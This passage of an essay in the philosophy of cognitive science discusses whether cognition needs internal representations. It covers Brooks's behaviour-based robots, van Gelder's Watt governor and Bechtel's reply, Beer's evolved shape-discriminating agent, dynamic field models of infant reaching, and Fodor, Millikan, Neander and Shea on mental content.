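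### Herbert and the drink can

Herbert, a later robot that Jonathan Connell programmed, roamed the MIT laboratory's offices and collected empty drink cans from people's desks. While it avoided obstacles and followed walls, a laser scanned the space ahead for anything shaped like a can. When the laser detected one, the robot turned and moved until its arm lined up with the can.

The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels rather than receiving a message from the part of Herbert that found the can. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm reached out and began to search. Sensors on the hand located the can, and the hand moved until it had a finger on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the closed hand made the arm pull back. Each step changed the robot's situation in a way that triggered the next, and no part of Herbert contained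 a plan for fetching a can.

A person could therefore hand Herbert a can. When the can broke the beam, the fingers closed and the arm withdrew, just as if the robot had found the can itself. A robot following a plan would have needed some provision for being handed one. Herbert also did not store the can's position, so nobody could have fooled it by moving the can. For the same reason, once its sensors had lost a can, Herbert could not have found it in the dark the way the person at the desk found the cup.

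Brooks concluded from such robots that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough does not need a copy. This also avoids much of the frame problem. A robot that needs to know whether the lamp is still on the desk can look, instead of deducing the answer from a record of its actions. But a robot can see only what is there. Dennett's robot could not see what would happen if it pulled the wagon out, and it would learn by looking that the bomb was on the wagon only if it already had some reason to check.

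Brooks also argued that moving and sensing robustly are the hard part of intelligence. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while humans have had writing for less than five thousand years. He took this to suggest that reasoning is fairly simple once moving and sensing are in place. He considered the alternative, that symbols were the decisive invention and sped up later progress, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his. His argument supports building the lower abilities first, but it does not show that the later ones work in the same way.

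### Were there really no representations?

Brooks described the repulsive forces in his robot Allen as an "internal representation", despite titling his famous paper *Intelligence without Representation*. The kind of representation he rejected was a central description of the world in symbols that every part of the system consults. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes the basic units of his robots as reflexes, with no inner states that could change. But Brooks said the units had registers to hold values and timers that could change their state.

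The smallest robot, Squirt, used such states to respond to past sounds. It hid in the dark and worked out the direction of a sound from the difference in its arrival times at two microphones. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved in the direction the noise had come from. The noise was over by then, so something in Squirt's 1,300 bytes of program and data must have recorded the direction. That record is tiny, but it stands in for something absent, and it would send Squirt to the wrong place if the people who made the noise had since moved on. Brooks's robots therefore count against claim (a), that action depends on a rich internal model, but do little to undermine claim (b), that even basic cognition involves states with content.

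Other researchers were making related arguments about people. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), analysed films of office workers using a photocopier whose help system interpreted their actions by matching them to a plan. The machine could detect little besides operations on its own controls and doors, so it repeatedly misjudged what they were doing. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource, as a canoeist may plan a route through rapids but rely on skill once in the water. In the same year Philip Agre and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. According to Rafiee and Sutton, it played competently without an explicit model of the world. Pengi identified objects by their role in the action, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and had no permanent name for each bee. In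 a 1986 paper, Agre and Chapman had argued that abstract reasoning emerges from this kind of concrete activity.

### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, published in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. He understood Brooks to be claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and agreed that a surprising amount does not. Even in a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can tell from the pieces on the table whether a new one fits, and when unsure, can try it to see which corner matters. The player doesn't need to look ahead, because a correct placement never spoils a later one.

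Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires working out how many cups, how much water and how many biscuits to bring, and how to arrange them on the tray so that the stack does not fall on the way to the parlour. Nothing visible in the kitchen determines the answers. Kirsh listed other activities with the same feature: predicting what other people will do, preparing for distant dangers, following a new recipe, and producing most of what people say. Philosophers later called tasks of this general kind "representation-hungry".

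Kirsh also doubted that the design could generalise. If Herbert's successors recognise a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny circle, that ability does not help them pick up a coffee cup. One might add a table that matches shapes to grasps, but the right grip also depends on weight, hardness and smoothness, so the table would become enormous. It seems easier to compute the grip from a description of the object. The description Kirsh had in mind would be the sort of intermediate representation that Marr posited, though it would not involve concepts.

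A robot built on Brooks's principles might choose a midnight snack by opening the refrigerator and taking whatever best meets its strongest need at that moment. But Kirsh would skip an unappetising breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch, which requires weighing a meal he cannot see against one he can. He concluded that a useful household robot would need symbols at least some of the time.

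Kirsh answered the objection that there is no time for such thinking by arguing that speakers choose among dozens of words in a fraction of a second, and nobody doubts that concepts are involved. The example also weakens Dreyfus's case, because speakers are not aware of putting their sentences together. The fact that an activity feels unreflective is therefore poor evidence that the person is not using stored knowledge.

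Kirsh argues more convincingly about what the robots lacked than about what any robot must have. He admitted that how people choose words so quickly was "a total mystery", and his paper repeatedly uses the phrase "it is hard to see how", which is close to the fault Papert found in Dreyfus. Still, Brooks's principle does not cover advice, tea and voucher lunches, because what matters in each is not there to be sensed.

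### What became of the programme

By the time Kirsh's reply appeared, Brooks's group had a robot with a map. Toto, which Maja Matarić programmed, wandered along walls and corridors. Each time it recognised a new landmark, another of its behaviours became the "place" for that landmark and linked itself to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When a person pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activity spread from the goal through these links and guided it there. Brooks emphasised that no central program held or read the map. The map was still an internal model in the ordinary sense, since it let Toto head for places it could not currently sense, and it could be wrong. Toto sometimes got lost and had to find its position on the map again.

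The same thing happened with commercial robots. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners spiraled and bounced across a floor without mapping it. In 2015 the company added a model with a camera and a map, which could clean in rows and, after recharging, resume where it had left off.

Walking robots have also gone back to models. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the agility of Boston Dynamics' Atlas to careful engineering and model predictive control rather than learning. In that method, the controller uses equations describing the robot's body to predict how it will move over the next few moments, applies the best forces it finds, measures the result and predicts again. Brooks recommended this kind of repeated measurement, but the equations are an explicit internal model, and they contributed to the kind of skill he thought models hindered.

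Rafiee and Sutton, who share much of Brooks's outlook, concede that in 2026 many robots still have separate modules for perception, planning and control. They also complain that engineers rely heavily on simulation and offline training, so robots do much of their learning away from the world. Other recent robots look more like Brooks's. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes some policies that turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements, without a separate stage for building a map. Researchers also train world models, which predict what the robot will see next and can be used for planning. The survey traces the term back to Craik.

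A direct policy differs from a subsumption architecture, though. Brooks's engineers could explain what every wire in Herbert did, while a trained network has an enormous number of connections that nobody designed individually. The network may therefore contain a model even though no engineer put one there, and a 2025 theorem implies that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its surroundings.

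## Van Gelder and Beer: cognition as a dynamical system

Fodor's 1975 case rested on the lack of any plausible alternative to computation. Brooks offered his robots as an alternative, but they still ran on small processors that passed messages to one another. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave James Watt's governor, a device from the 1780s that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, as an example of skilful control without any computation. He proposed that minds may be more like the governor than like a computer.

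### State, rule and attractor

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A cup of coffee is an example, with its temperature as its state. Suppose the coffee starts at 80 degrees in a room at 20, and each minute it loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. It will be at 74 degrees after one minute and 68.6 after two, and it will approach 20 degrees whatever temperature it starts from. Mathematicians call 20 degrees an attractor, a state that the system moves toward from the states around it.

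If the cup is in a small sealed box, the air warms as the coffee cools, and the warmer air slows the cooling. The rule for how each one's temperature changes now includes the temperature of the other. The two are coupled, so nobody can work out what one will do without following the other. Dynamical theorists think that an animal's brain, its body and its surroundings are coupled in this way.

This definition is so broad that it includes computers. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) counts Turing machines among his examples of dynamical systems. He also recalls that when the philosopher Patricia Churchland responded to the idea that the brain is a dynamical system, she said it was obviously true and asked what the research programme was. The disputed claim is that equations relating quantities such as angles and firing rates explain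 cognition better than rules for operating on symbols do.

### Two governors

A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, which might drive the looms in a mill. If someone disconnects half the looms, the wheel speeds up, and if the fire burns low, it slows down. A valve controls the flow of steam, so keeping the speed steady means opening and closing the valve by the right amount at the right time.

Van Gelder imagined a computational governor that would do this in steps. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, moves the valve, and starts again. This governor contains values that stand for the speed and the pressure, calculates with them, works through a cycle, and has separate parts for separate jobs. Van Gelder thought a device with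 one of these features would usually have the others.

Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that the flywheel turns. Two arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle on hinges. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing outward and upward, and a linkage connects them to the valve so that it closes as they rise. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, *l* the length of the arm and *w* the rate at which the arms rotate, then

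d²θ/dt² = *w*² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt.

The left side is the acceleration of the arm's swing. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the next is the pull of gravity (*g* is 9.81 metres per second squared), and the last is friction at the hinge. When an arm has settled at a constant angle, the left side and the friction are both zero, so the other two terms must balance. Dividing them by sin θ gives

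cos θ = *g*/(*l* *w*²).

If the arms are half a metre long, the angle is about 57 degrees at 6 radians a second and about 66 degrees at 7. Below roughly 4.4 radians a second, no angle satisfies the equation, and the arms hang straight down.

Suppose the looms stop and the spindle quickly speeds up from 6 radians a second to 7. At first the arms remain at 57 degrees, where the outward term is about 22.4 and the gravity term about 16.4, so they accelerate upward at about 6 radians per second squared. As they rise, the valve narrows and the engine slows, so the angle they are moving toward falls before they reach it. The engine has its own equation, in which the angle of the arms affects how fast the engine's speed changes. The arms and the engine are therefore coupled, like the coffee and the air in the box.

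No part of Watt's governor stores the desired speed. The speed it maintains depends on the arms, the balls and the linkage. Its control is only approximate, because a lighter load needs less steam, so the arms must be higher, and they stay higher only if the engine runs slightly faster.

### Does the angle stand for the speed?

The angle of the arms depends on the speed of the engine, and the valve responds to the angle. Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle represents the speed, and he gave four reasons. William Bechtel (1998) rejected all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

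Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor contain no mention of representations. Bechtel replied that the word doesn't matter if the explanation includes something that stands in for the speed and a part that uses this stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle that can.

Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the angle of the governor's arms and the engine's speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed that a representation also needs a user. Unlike a tree's rings, the angle has a user, since Watt designed the valve linkage to respond to it.

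Van Gelder thought that the correlation between arm angle and engine speed was too poor to count as representation. Just after the looms stop, the arms are still at the angle for 6 radians a second, although the spindle is already turning at 7. The angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, yet it controls the valve the whole time. Bechtel answered that a representation can lag behind what it represents, and can be wrong. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that an alarm for radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms.

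Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continually determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not both stand in for something and change it. For example, the reading on a car's speedometer affects how hard the driver presses the pedal, which affects the speed, which affects the reading, and the dial still represents the speed.

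Bechtel is right that delay and feedback do not rule out representation, but his standard is easy to meet. The spindle carries information about the flywheel to the arms, which use it, and Watt put it there for that purpose. By Bechtel's standard, then, the spindle's rotation represents the flywheel's speed, and so does the position of each rod between the arms and the valve. If every useful link in a causal chain represents the links before it, calling the arms' angle a representation adds little to calling it a link. William Ramsey has proposed a stricter test, which requires a state to perform its function by standing for something and not merely by passing on an effect.

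Bechtel did not think the governor was a particularly interesting case of representation either. He was defending simple stand-ins like those in the visual system, and left the defence of concepts and plans to others. He suspected that the dynamicists' real target was the sentence-like format. Van Gelder and Robert Port had written in 1995 that the states and attractors of a dynamical system can be representations, but they rejected the idea that the system's rules apply to representations. The rule in Fodor's string machine operates on strings that have meanings, such as "gav", whereas a dynamical model's rule operates on numbers, and patterns in those numbers may or may not have meanings.

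### Catching circles

Nobody would say that a governor thinks, whereas Beer wanted to study the simplest behaviour that raises real questions about cognition. He chose telling two shapes apart. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Andy Clark noted that this kind of behaviour looks suited to the traditional method of breaking a problem into parts. A designer in Marr's tradition might have one process find the object's outline, another measure its width and a third compare the width with a stored value.

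Beer instead used simulated evolution to find a solution. His agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall toward it. It should end up under circles, which are 30 units wide, and away from diamonds, which are about 42 units wide. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal when the object it hits is closer. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also affect one another and drive two motor neurons. The evolutionary program kept the networks that performed well, varied their settings, and tested them again. Seven of Beer's fourteen runs on this task produced agents that scored over 90%. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 falls from random positions.

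This agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away after a sweep or two. The sweeping probably makes the shapes easier to tell apart, since the seven rays would give almost the same picture of either one early in the fall.

Beer found that the agent responded mainly to width. A corner on either side of an object was enough to make the agent avoid it, while a corner pointing toward the agent made almost no difference. The agent caught objects of various shapes if they were less than about 33 units wide.

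To explain this behaviour, he calculated how fast the agent would end up moving if an object stayed still at a given point in its view. This speed is an attractor, but the agent always lags behind it, because the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond. The delay makes the agent overshoot, which produces the sweeps. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart. In a central zone of the agent's view, the attractor is a speed of zero. Circles usually enter this zone when the sweeping has nearly died out, and the agent stops beneath them. Because diamonds are wider, the regions that make the agent move away are larger, and it usually moves away before it can stop.

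The agent also wrongly caught objects about 40 units wide, which are nearly as wide as the diamonds. Beer's analysis explained the mistake and predicted that the agent would make it in two more ranges of greater width. He tested wider diamonds and found both ranges, beginning at about 48 and 59 units. A system that measured the width and compared it with 33 units would have avoided all of these objects.

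The agent does not decide at a single moment. Beer replaced circles with diamonds, and diamonds with circles, at different times during the fall. Depending on when the switch happened, the agent either kept its original response or changed it, and it could become committed and then uncommitted again. Real brains may work differently. In 2025 Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues published recordings from hundreds of neurons in rats that listened to clicks on both sides and chose the side with more. The neural activity followed the clicks at first, then quickly changed direction and continued largely independently of them. Only clicks before this change affected the rat's choice. Dynamical analysis can therefore also reveal something close to a discrete decision.

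Beer found no circle or corner detectors in his agent, and no combination of interneurons whose activity stood for width. The same interneurons are active at several points in the fall, for both circles and diamonds. He concluded that their activity matters because it shapes what the agent does next and how it responds to later input. When he briefly cut one connection as the agent was about to stop under a circle, it moved away instead. Beer compared such mistakes to a mistimed toss in juggling, which ruins the pattern but is not a false statement about anything.

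Beer did not think that a creature needs representations to be free of its immediate stimuli. An agent with internal states can respond differently to the same sight depending on what has happened to it, and almost every physical system has internal states. He admitted that his agent always has the object in view, so its task is a weak test of the claim that representations stand in for absent things. In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams studied a harder task, in which the right response to a falling object depended on its size relative to another that had fallen earlier. They analysed the agent's dynamics and traced how information about the objects moved through the network and combined into a response. Once the earlier object has gone, some state of the agent has to preserve information about its size. The lack of representations in the 2003 agent may therefore be due as much to its task as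 to the nature of dynamical systems.

### Where the toy used to be

Jean Piaget discovered a mistake that babies make between about seven and twelve months. An adult hides a toy under lid A, and the baby finds it. After a few rounds, the adult hides the toy under a nearby lid B while the baby watches. If the baby has to wait a few seconds before searching, they often reach for A. Piaget thought babies of this age do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do with it.

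Two findings by Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues in 1999 fit this explanation badly. Babies make the same mistake when there is no toy and the adult only draws attention to a lid. They also mostly stop making it if they sit for the reaches to A and stand for the reach to B, although a misunderstanding about hidden objects should not depend on posture.

Thelen, Schöner, Scheier and Smith (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, proposed that the mistake comes from how babies prepare to reach. Their model is a field, a row of points that each correspond to a direction in which the baby could reach. Every point *x* has an activation *u*. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives the basic equation:

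τ ∂*u*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*u*(*x*, *t*) + *h* + *S*(*x*, *t*) + ∫ *w*(*x* − *x*′) σ(*u*(*x*′, *t*)) d*x*′.

The first two terms on the right pull each point toward a negative resting level *h*, and τ sets how quickly this happens. *S* is the input, which here comes from the lids, the adult's gesture and the traces of earlier reaches. The last term adds the effects of the other points. Active points excite their neighbours and inhibit points further away, while σ makes the effect of points with low activation almost zero. The field tends to form a single peak, which gives the direction of the reach.

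A simplified example without the last term shows why waiting matters. Suppose that hiding the toy at B gives B an input of 6 units, which halves every second, and that earlier reaches give A a steady 2 units. After one second B has 3 units and A has 2, so the baby reaches for B. After two seconds B has only 1.5, so the baby reaches for A.

In the model, older infants have a higher resting level, so the gesture at B can raise the activation there enough for neighbouring points to keep one another active after the input has faded. The baby then reaches for B even after a wait. A change in one number therefore accounts for the improvement that Piaget attributed to a new concept. The theory also predicts that very young babies will not make the mistake, because their earlier reaches leave only weak traces. In 2006 experimenters found that five-month-olds did reach correctly.

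Thelen and colleagues opposed explanations of the mistake in terms of concepts of objects or other static mental structures. But the field itself may be a representation. In younger babies, a peak is most like a command to reach in a certain direction. The lasting peak in older babies does more. It is at B only because the toy went there, and it guides the reach when nothing in view marks the place. If the adult secretly moved the toy, the baby would reach for B and find nothing, much as the person in the dark misses the cup a colleague has moved. This peak meets the definition of a mental representation about as well as a stored position does.

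Some of the model's developers came to accept this. In 2003 John Spencer and Gregor Schöner wrote about bridging a "representational gap" in the dynamical approach, and treated stable peaks as representational states. The field model therefore counts against the idea that babies have a rich internal model of objects, but it does not show that they lack states with content.

### No representations, or no need for them?

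Anthony Chemero, in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), distinguished the claim that cognitive systems contain no representations from the claim that scientists can explain what these systems do without mentioning representations, whether or not there are any. Chemero thought that the first claim is probably false, given the definitions that people in the debate usually accept, but that the second might be true. The first claim still has supporters. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a psychologist's blog post about one of Chemero's later books, describes the radical position as the view that the brain does not represent the world in any way.

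The case for the claim about explanation is that once an equation gives the angle of the governor's arms at every moment, adding that the angle represents the speed predicts nothing new. A well-known example from human movement supports it. If you wag your two index fingers in parallel, like a pair of windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point they switch to moving as mirror images of each other. They don't switch back if you slow down. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles:

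dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

The mirror pattern is φ = 0, and the parallel one is φ = 180 degrees. If a small disturbance ε moves the fingers away from the parallel pattern, the equation becomes approximately dε/dt = (*a* − 4*b*)ε. The disturbance dies out if 4*b* is greater than *a* and grows if 4*b* is smaller. Near the mirror pattern the equation becomes dε/dt = −(*a* + 4*b*)ε, so disturbances there always die out. Haken, Kelso and Bunz assumed that *b* falls relative to *a* as the fingers speed up, so the parallel pattern eventually becomes unstable. They also predicted that the fingers would take longer to recover from disturbances just before the switch, and experimenters found this too.

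The explanation does not refer to representations, but it also leaves out how the nervous system produces *a* and *b*, so it does not show that the mechanism contains none. Carlos Zednik (2011) notes that philosophers usually take dynamical explanations to work like this one, by fitting behaviour to a law. He argues that some dynamical explanations, including Beer's analysis and the field model, also describe a mechanism by its parts and their interactions. Bechtel, in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, makes a similar point about the governor, although van Gelder had said that it does not divide into parts with separate jobs.

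The claim about explanation is less convincing when a theory includes the mechanism. Anyone who uses the field model to predict where a baby will reach has to know that the lasting peak formed where it did because of where the toy went. Chemero could reply that this is just a fact about causes, and that calling the peak a representation adds nothing to it. But the same fact explains why the baby finds the toy if it is still there and fails if someone has moved it, and most theorists posit representations to explain success and failure in this way.

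Recent modelling doesn't clearly favour either side. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted tiny neural networks to the choices of individual people and animals in six tasks that involved learning which options pay off. Networks with one to four units often predicted the choices better than standard models, in which each variable is an estimate of how good an option is. Nobody had decided in advance what the units would stand for, so to understand them Ji-An, Benna and Mattar plotted the strength of a network's preference for one option against how much the next outcome would change it. In other words, they plotted the system's state against the change in that state. One can use this graph to describe the learning without calling the preference an estimate of anything, though a classical theorist could still say that it is one.

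## Enactivism and the problem of how a brain state gets its meaning

Anyone who says that the lasting peak in an older baby's field represents the toy's location assumes that the peak is about that location rather than the hand that hid the toy. Fodor's theory of inner sentences requires a similar assumption. His rules operate on the shapes of symbols. Shape does not determine meaning, so he agreed that some relation between people and the world must determine it. Causation is the obvious candidate. Horses cause people to think of horses, so perhaps an inner symbol means whatever causes it.

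Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the symbol HORSE. If a symbol means whatever causes it, HORSE must mean "horse or cow in the dark", and the person's thought is true, because the animal is a cow in the dark. Every other mistake would count as true in the same way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes a list of things joined by "or".

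Concepts also have unwanted causes that are not mistakes. Thinking about platypuses may lead someone to think of cows, but as Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content*, COW does not mean "cow or thought about platypuses". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also lists LSD, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs. When someone sees a horse, a pattern of light on the retina also causes HORSE, but the thought is about horses, not the retina.

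Dretske tried to separate the right causes from the wrong ones by appealing to training. A teacher makes sure that the learner applies HORSE only to horses, and after training any other cause produces an error. Fodor objected that a cow in the dark that triggers the symbol after training would also have triggered it during training. The learner has therefore acquired a response to both horses and cows in the dark, unless what counts is what the teacher meant to teach. But what the teacher meant is something the theory was supposed to explain.

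Another option is that HORSE means horse because of what the person believes about horses. Fodor held a view of this kind early on but gave it up. The philosopher George Berkeley believed that chairs exist only in minds, yet he could still think about chairs. If everything people believed about a thing contributed to their concept of it, hardly any two people would share a concept.

### Fodor's solution

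Fodor published his own answer in 1987 and called it asymmetric dependence. HORSE means horse if

1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, while horses do not depend in this way on the other causes;
3. the dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

If the person learned to tell cows from horses at night, cows would stop causing HORSE, but horses would still cause it. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows would stop too, because cows cause it only when someone mistakes them for horses. The link between cows and HORSE depends on the link between horses and HORSE, but not the other way round, so HORSE means horse and the thought about the cow is false.

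Fodor added the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating does not mean food. Once the dog has learned to salivate at the bell, it does not stop as soon as food loses its effect, so the third condition excludes this case.

The main objection is that only meaning seems to explain the dependence. HORSE is a neural event, and there is no obvious reason why a cow should be able to cause it only because horses can. Electrodes could surely cause it whether or not horses did. It would be circular to say that the dependence holds because HORSE means horse and people mistake cows for horses, since Fodor uses the dependence to explain meaning.

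Fodor's defenders might say instead that cows in the dark cause HORSE because they look like horses. But if horses changed their appearance, cows in the dark would go on causing HORSE until people noticed. The cow link would then depend on a certain look, and HORSE would mean that look. Fodor replied that no single look is involved. People also detect horses by smell, by hoofprints, or by being told that there is one in the barn, and given the right background beliefs almost anything can make someone think of a horse. He did not believe that a symbol could mean an open-ended list of such cues. This is a fair reason to deny that HORSE means a look, but it still doesn't explain why the cow link depends on horses.

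Boghossian raises a different objection, about differences that nobody can detect. He imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs chemically from water but behaves differently only in gravity so strong that no human could survive to measure it. Whatever lets water cause WATER would let ABC cause it too, so on Fodor's theory WATER cannot mean water alone. Fodor had already excluded substances that exist only on distant planets by requiring that a symbol's meaning include only things that have actually caused the symbol. Boghossian therefore puts traces of ABC in our own lakes, where it would occasionally cause WATER. Most people would still regard it as an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold. Fodor's requirement also creates a problem for UNICORN, since no unicorn has ever caused anyone to think it.

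### What the state is for

Biologists distinguish what an organ does from what it is for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pumped. A damaged heart that pumps nothing still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. Fodor's rivals hope to use the same distinction to explain how a mental symbol can misrepresent something. Perhaps the symbol HORSE has the function of responding to horses, and fails to perform it when a cow triggers it. Natural selection has not had time to act on symbols for horses or carburettors in particular, but learning also preserves some brain structures because of what they do, so most of these theorists allow that learning can create functions too.

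Dretske's account of false belief, as a structure that does badly at its job of carrying information, is a theory of this kind. In 1986 he tested the idea on the example of ocean-floor bacteria that cannot tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which in their part of the world also means downward, into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake, but Dretske saw that one could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they indicated it correctly.

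Ruth Millikan shifted attention from what causes a state to what uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) explains her theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances, and the length and direction of one part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of the flowers. Other bees then fly accordingly. In the past, such flights found food when the flowers were where the dance indicated, and that success is why bees still respond to dances. The dance therefore represents nectar at a certain place. Similarly, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap represents danger even if many slaps are false alarms, because danger had to be present only often enough to make diving worthwhile. Millikan therefore does not need Dretske's strict probability of 1.

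Philosophers have long argued over what a frog's brain state represents when the frog snaps at something small, dark and moving. Researchers have found cells in toads, which are close relatives of frogs, that fire when something shaped and moving like a worm comes into view, whether or not it is edible. On Millikan's account the frog's state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught food, so a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has misrepresented it. Karen Neander thought instead that a visual state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. The frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected them for detecting it. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. Frogs can still misrepresent on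 Neander's view, as when a frog with a certain kind of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

Neander also had an answer to the problem of whether the frog's brain state represents a small moving thing or the light from it. The frog's visual system responds to the thing by responding to the light. Neander argued that the system evolved to respond to the light because this was a way of responding to the thing, and not the reverse, so the state represents the thing.

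Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan's account with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state must mean that there are no snorf here. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly run toward it, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. Millikan accepted this consequence because she thought a state need not represent what causes it. An animal can recognise food, for example, even though it cannot see that the food is nutritious.

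Neander's answer identifies the features that trigger the state, and Millikan's explains why the animal has the state. But they disagree about when the animal is wrong, which a theory of content was supposed to settle. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to resolve the disagreement and reports a consensus that none is convincing. Egan concludes that the answer depends on the scientist's purpose.

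### Content and success

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is an influential recent attempt to defend the view that brain states have content. Shea starts from behaviour that reliably produces a result, in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. The result must also help to explain why the system behaves as it does, because natural selection or learning favoured the behaviour that produces it, or because it has helped the organism survive. The system must also have internal states whose relation to the world it can exploit. Some correlate with things outside the system, and others are related to one another as things outside are, like points on a map. On Shea's account, a state's content is the condition whose relation to the state explains the system's success in producing the result.

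Reaching for the cup illustrates Shea's account. People can find a cup from different starting positions and in different light, and they learned to do so because it got them cups. Some neural state correlates with the cup's position, and this correlation explains how the hand gets there. On Shea's account, the state therefore represents the cup's position. When a colleague moves the cup in the dark, the state no longer matches where the cup is, which explains why the hand misses. The state's content thus helps explain behavior.

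Shea's requirements are not very demanding. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops does not satisfy them, but one that closes them either in the cold or in dim light barely meets the requirement for a range of inputs. Not everyone will object to this. According to the 2025 overview in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists agree that river pebbles represent nothing and that some activity in the visual system probably represents something, but they disagree about much in between, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals bacteria use to sense their numbers.

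### A world that is not given in advance

Enactivists reject the assumption that theories like these start from. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named the position in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Marr had supposed that the world has its properties before anyone looks at it, and that the job of vision is to recover them in the head. Varela, Thompson and Rosch argued that an animal's activity and history shape both the animal and its world.

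Their main example was colour. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same shade to a person. Pigeons have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, so they probably group the same surfaces differently. No physical property of the surfaces picks out the human grouping as the one that vision ought to recover. Yet the brain does not invent colours either. The colours of flowers and the eyes of bees influenced each other's evolution.

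This is a strong argument against assuming that the properties people see were there all along, but it does not follow that nothing in the head has content. A pigeon could represent a surface as belonging to a group that matters only to pigeons, and could sometimes get it wrong, just as people can misjudge which stairs their own legs can climb. The example of colour is a bigger problem for theories on which meaning comes from reliable causes. Angela Mendelovici has pointed out that if surfaces have no colours, then experiences of red misrepresent every time, and always in the same way. A theory that identifies the meaning of RED with whatever regularly causes it cannot allow for this.

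Varela and his colleagues also drew on biology. A living thing keeps producing and repairing itself, and must keep conditions such as its temperature and nutrient supply within limits to survive. Things can therefore go well or badly for it by its own standards, which does not seem to be true of a stone. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, extends this idea to fungi. A mycelium, the network of threads through which a fungus feeds, regrows in the direction where it earlier found food, even after someone has moved it. Fungi that have survived one stress respond better to later ones, and the improvement lasts through several cell divisions. Šekrst calls this memory without representation. The fungus uses its altered structure to stay alive, whereas a tree does not use the bend that past winds have left in a branch.

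The fungus that regrows toward food that is no longer there is in much the same position as the person whose colleague has moved the cup. Šekrst denies that the fungus's structure represents the food, because fungi have no machinery for encoding symbols. That is a good reason to deny that fungi have a language of thought, but Millikan and Shea do not require symbols for representation. The structure once varied with the direction of food and now guides growth because it did, which is close to what they mean by a representation. An enactivist who denies that it is one therefore needs an argument against Millikan's and Shea's theories too.

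### The hard problem of content

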